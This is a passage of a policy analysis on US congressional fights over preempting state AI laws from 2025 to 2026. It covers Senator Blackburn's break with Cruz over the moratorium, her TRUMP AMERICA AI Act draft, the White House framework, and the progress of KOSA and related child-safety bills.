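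State officials had opposed the moratorium for weeks. In early June, 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a letter against it, according to the Transparency Coalition. *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'* (Gross, 2025) reported that the 17 Republican governors sent their letter on the Friday before the deal. This opposition helps explain Blackburn's unease and her colleagues' readiness to follow her, but it explains less about Monday's reversal, since she already knew of the opposition when she made the deal.

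Blackburn's decision mattered because Democrats were united. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the moratorium, they would need four Republicans to join them. Gross named three who were expected to oppose it: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn would have been the fourth. Collins cosponsored her amendment, as did Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, according to the Congressional Record (2025).

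The same arithmetic casts doubt on Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed easily. If Hawley, Moran and Johnson had still opposed the compromise, the Senate would have split 50–50 even with Blackburn's support, and Vice President JD Vance would have had to break the tie. One more Republican defector would have defeated the compromise. When the deal was announced, it was unclear whether it would satisfy Hawley or Johnson, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*.

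Cruz blamed "outside interests," naming China, Governor Newsom and other Democratic politicians, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and "transgender groups." Weingarten's union, the American Federation of Teachers, had signed the coalition's letter, but so had two conservative groups, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy. Brown and O'Brien pointed out that Cruz left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who opposed him. Those Republicans are much more likely than Newsom to have influenced a Republican from Tennessee.

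The burden test best explains why Blackburn changed her mind when she did. It gave her critics a specific objection on the two subjects she cared about most, children's safety and Tennessee's musicians. Support from governors and the populist right then made it politically safer for her to abandon the compromise, and Democrats supplied most of the votes she needed.

### What the 99–1 vote measured

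By the time the senators voted, Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and proposed that they delete what was left. A Republican who favored preemption could no longer save it, and voting to keep the moratorium would have meant publicly opposing child-safety groups and perhaps the senator's own governor. Republican leaders also wanted to finish the budget bill by 4 July.

Several of the 99 senators who voted to strike the measure had not changed their views on preemption. Cruz threatened to bring the measure back, according to Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation*. Todd Young had wanted a short moratorium to force Congress to act. Blackburn still wanted federal law to displace state law once federal law protected children.

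Monday's counts are a better guide to where senators stood, although they are rough and most Republicans had not declared a position on the compromise. They suggest that the Democrats and a handful of Republicans firmly opposed the moratorium, while many other Republicans might have accepted a five-year version. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media said after the vote that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived."

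## What Blackburn's own AI bill would preempt, and what the bargain has produced

### Preemption returns in late 2025

Republican lawmakers took up preemption again within five months of the 99–1 vote. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by 19 November 2025 they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. One reported idea was to add preemption to a package of child-safety bills and win Blackburn's support with the NO FAKES Act, which she had made one of her conditions in July. But the child-safety bills would have been worth little to her without a duty of care, which House leaders had resisted since 2024.

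President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December, before Congress had acted. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* reported that the order called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws and for a national standard that Congress could take up. The order worried officials in California, which had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Trump still needed Congress to override state laws because an executive order cannot repeal them.

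Blackburn answered on 19 December with an outline of her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a release from her office, she praised Trump for seeking federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty" and promised "one federal rulebook for AI." Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, who had attacked her June compromise as a loophole for technology companies, endorsed the outline. Davis even praised Trump's order for trying to end the "50-state patchwork," which had been Cruz's complaint. Their support suggests that in June they had mainly objected to freezing state law without federal rules to back it up.

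### Inside the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

On 18 March 2026, Blackburn released a discussion draft of her AI bill, a text for comment that she had not formally introduced. She told a hearing that day that Trump had asked her "to take a shot at drafting this." She had also been working with the White House on it, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), called the 291-page draft the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed in the United States.

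Much of the draft consists of other bills. Title IV is KOSA, and Blackburn added two titles to fill its gap on stand-alone chatbots. Title I would require chatbot developers to use reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users of any age, and the FTC would set minimum safeguards. Title V contains Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would make chatbot companies verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. A company whose chatbot solicited sexual conduct from a minor or encouraged suicide could be fined up to $100,000 per offense.

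The draft would also let more parties enforce such duties than KOSA would. Under Title VII, the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals could sue AI developers over defective products, including for deaths and psychological harm. Only the FTC could enforce KOSA's duty of care. A parent who blamed a chatbot for a child's death could therefore bring a federal claim under Blackburn's draft even if the FTC did not act.

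Two years after enactment, Title III would end Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what users post. Blackburn's much milder December proposal would have removed that protection from platforms that purposefully facilitated or solicited criminal content, and required platforms to tell users about parental controls. The March version would affect every website that hosts users' posts, whether or not it uses AI, and would give many more companies a reason to fight the bill.

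For creators, Title XII contains the NO FAKES Act, which would make people liable for distributing an unauthorized digital replica and platforms liable for knowingly hosting one. Title XV would declare that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use, the copyright exception AI companies rely on.

### A floor or a ceiling

"One federal rulebook" sounds like a ceiling, a federal maximum that no state may exceed. The preemption clauses are much narrower than the slogan. Blackburn's office described them in two versions of its *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, one for the December outline and one for the March draft, and lawyers who read the draft added detail. By subject, they work as follows:

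- **Children on online platforms (Title IV).** Federal law would displace a state law only where the two directly conflict, and states could protect minors more strictly, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.
- **Digital replicas (Title XII).** The December outline would "largely preempt" state laws on the subject in order to create a national standard. The March summary describes the new liability but lists no preemption.
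- **Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.** The December outline would have preempted state rules on how developers manage these risks. Blackburn's office listed no such provision in March.
- **General laws (Title XVII).** The act would not preempt any "generally applicable law" that may address AI.

Blackburn's child-safety rules for platforms therefore set a minimum that states can exceed. Her draft is less explicit about chatbots, because Title XVII protects general laws and a state law on companion chatbots is not general. But protecting some state laws does not preempt the others. Where Congress has not expressly preempted state law, courts normally set aside a state law only if a company cannot obey both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs the federal law.

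Blackburn's bill would probably not preempt the hypothetical companion-chatbot law that the June compromise left exposed, because a company could obey both that law and the GUARD Act. It would preempt a state law guaranteeing 16-year-olds access to AI companions with a parent's consent, because Title V would forbid that access.

Blackburn's draft leaves state laws in place unless a particular clause displaces them, whereas the moratorium blocked all state regulation of AI and then listed exceptions. Her December outline spared general laws "including a body of common law," a phrase from the June compromise with Cruz, but it had no burden test. If the burden test drove her from the deal, one would expect her to rewrite the exemption this way.

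The draft would leave much of the patchwork of state AI laws in place, a drawback for anyone who wants uniform rules. Barnes & Thornburg pointed out in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) that the general savings clause could leave states considerable room to regulate, despite the promise of a single rulebook. AI companies would take on new federal duties while still having to meet most state ones.

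Blackburn had cited Tennessee's musicians in rejecting the moratorium, yet her own December outline would have "largely" displaced state laws on digital replicas, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Musicians would have gained a federal right valid in every state, but they might have lost the ELVIS Act's clause against voice-cloning software, depending on what the outline exempted.

### The White House framework

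On 20 March, two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-page document that differs from her bill on copyright, developer liability and Section 230.

The two also disagree on preemption. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers over AI infrastructure, and the rules for their own use of AI.

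This plan would protect a general law against exploiting children but not the companion-chatbot law, which applies only to AI and whose requirements a company could call an undue burden. The White House revived a version of the dispute between Blackburn and Cruz, although it did not make general laws pass a burden test.

The White House also asked for weaker child-safety rules than Blackburn did. Latham & Watkins lists parental controls, features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, limits on the use of children's data, and "commercially reasonable" age checks such as a parent's attestation, but no duty of care. Blackburn and the White House both spoke of one national standard in March 2026, but hers would let states pass stronger child-safety laws, which the White House's often would not allow.

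### The 2026 bargain

In June the two sides tried to make a trade in which the White House would accept KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, and Congress would preempt some state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. Blackburn led the talks for the Senate. Her spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety." Axios judged that her support, which the White House had lacked in its last attempt, would be key to passage. A rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state AI laws for three years.

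Blackburn's office did not say which state laws would be preempted. The narrowest version of such a trade is subject-matter preemption, in which Congress displaces state laws only on topics the federal bill covers. Because the package covered children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification, a strict rule of this kind would displace the state laws that Blackburn had defended in 2025. It would also leave in place Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, one of Cruz's main targets.

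Negotiators could avoid this by keeping KOSA's clause that lets states give minors stronger protections, but then the White House would get very little preemption in return for its support. To offer more, negotiators would have to preempt state laws on topics where the package set no federal rules. Blackburn had originally opposed the moratorium because it did that, so no version of the deal could give both sides most of what they wanted.

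According to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, factions in the White House disagreed over how much state law to preempt, and child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting any. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that the White House had already met with conservative groups and the anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN, and separately with technology companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Blackburn thought she had won one concession, and thanked the White House for having "signaled its support for the duty of care."

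Trump met with Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office on 20 July. He did not endorse her package at the meeting, according to Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Politico's anonymous sources said that Cruz doubted the package could pass the Senate, but Punchbowl News later reported that he would support it. Blackburn said the meeting continued their discussions and that she wanted an agreement "across the finish line before the end of the year." Duball attributed part of Trump and Cruz's apparent reluctance to the House, which had already passed its own bill.

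### The House and Senate versions

The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. That was 11 votes more than it needed. The bill combines 12 bills, including the House's version of KOSA, which has no duty of care, and adds parental controls that extend to AI chatbots.

On preemption, though, the House had moved toward the Senate. The Republicans' original bill restricted state law more. To win Democratic votes, Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, agreed with Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, to allow stricter state laws. Pallone called the result "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could even enact their own duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

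This only partly answers one objection to the House bill. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that social media companies now being sued over harm to children would use the bill in their defense. They could tell a judge that Congress had considered a duty to design safe products and had chosen not to impose one. Pallone's clause would help a state that passed an explicit duty of care, but it might do less for parents already suing under older law.

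The Senate Commerce Committee approved Blackburn's rewritten version of KOSA by voice vote on 5 August. In remarks published with the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz said the bill had 75 cosponsors. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that Blackburn told colleagues the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, which she called "toothless." In its *Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Approving KOSA* (2026), the child-safety group Fairplay called the Senate's KOSA the most protective bill under consideration.

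The committee approved three AI bills on the same day. Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for teenagers' accounts and make companies refer suicidal minors to crisis services. Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and set a default 30-day limit on how long a chatbot may keep a minor's personal information. The third bill would order a study of AI toys. These bills cover products that KOSA mostly does not, and they advanced without a deal on preemption. In 2025, critics of the moratorium had pointed to state chatbot bills because Congress had nothing comparable under way. A year later, Congress was considering such bills but had not enacted any of them.

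### Whether the break with Cruz froze KOSA

After Blackburn abandoned the compromise in July 2025, one prediction was that she had stalled KOSA by breaking with Cruz, who chaired the committee that controlled the bill. For a year this seemed right. KOSA sat in Cruz's committee for nearly fifteen months, and in June 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still saw a "serious chilling effect" on relations between the two senators.

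Cruz may have had reasons for the delay other than punishing Blackburn. He had publicly reaffirmed his support for KOSA in May 2026 and promised that the Senate would pass it again. In June he told Politico that he wanted to bring up bills with "a real chance of passing into law," and KOSA had already died once in the House.

The prediction was wrong about any lasting effect. Cruz put KOSA on the agenda, praised it and let it through without a recorded vote. Afterward, he said he would seek passage on the Senate floor and continue negotiating with the House, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. The break may well have delayed KOSA, but the House's refusal to accept a duty of care was a bigger obstacle and predates the moratorium.

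### From September to December 2026

In September a different Senate draft overtook Blackburn's package. Its sponsors were Cruz, Majority Leader Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who considered the draft the only viable AI safety bill before 2027. Blackburn was not a sponsor, and nothing in the reporting ties her to the drafting.

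The draft includes a different kind of "duty of care." Developers would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks," and the government could go to federal court to block a model's release, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The draft would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty to prevent catastrophes would do nothing about a chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm himself. If Congress passed such a bill without KOSA, and with preemption broad enough to cover chatbot laws, Blackburn would not have gotten what she asked for in 2025.

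That has not happened. Senators disagreed over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The annual defense bill offered another route because Congress treats it as must-pass legislation. In June the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Dick Durbin, filed two child-safety measures as amendments to it. The DEFIANCE Act targets explicit deepfakes made without consent, and the STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host sexual abuse images of children. Both could become law without settling anything about KOSA or state AI laws.

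As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted neither KOSA nor a general preemption of state AI laws. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Blackburn was elected governor of Tennessee on 3 November and will leave the Senate about four years before her term would have ended. KOSA still has Blumenthal and dozens of other cosponsors, so the bill can survive her departure. Her insistence that preemption wait for KOSA is less likely to survive. She could help defeat the moratorium in 2025 because Cruz needed her vote, and the White House negotiated with her in 2026 partly for the same reason. No other Republican senator has made KOSA a condition of preemption so publicly.

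Her interest in the outcome will also change when she becomes governor. Duball observed before the election that her views on technology could lead to the kinds of state bills she was trying to limit from Washington. If Congress adopts KOSA's floor, she could sign a stricter Tennessee law on children's use of social media. Under the White House framework, a Tennessee law written specifically for chatbots might be preempted.
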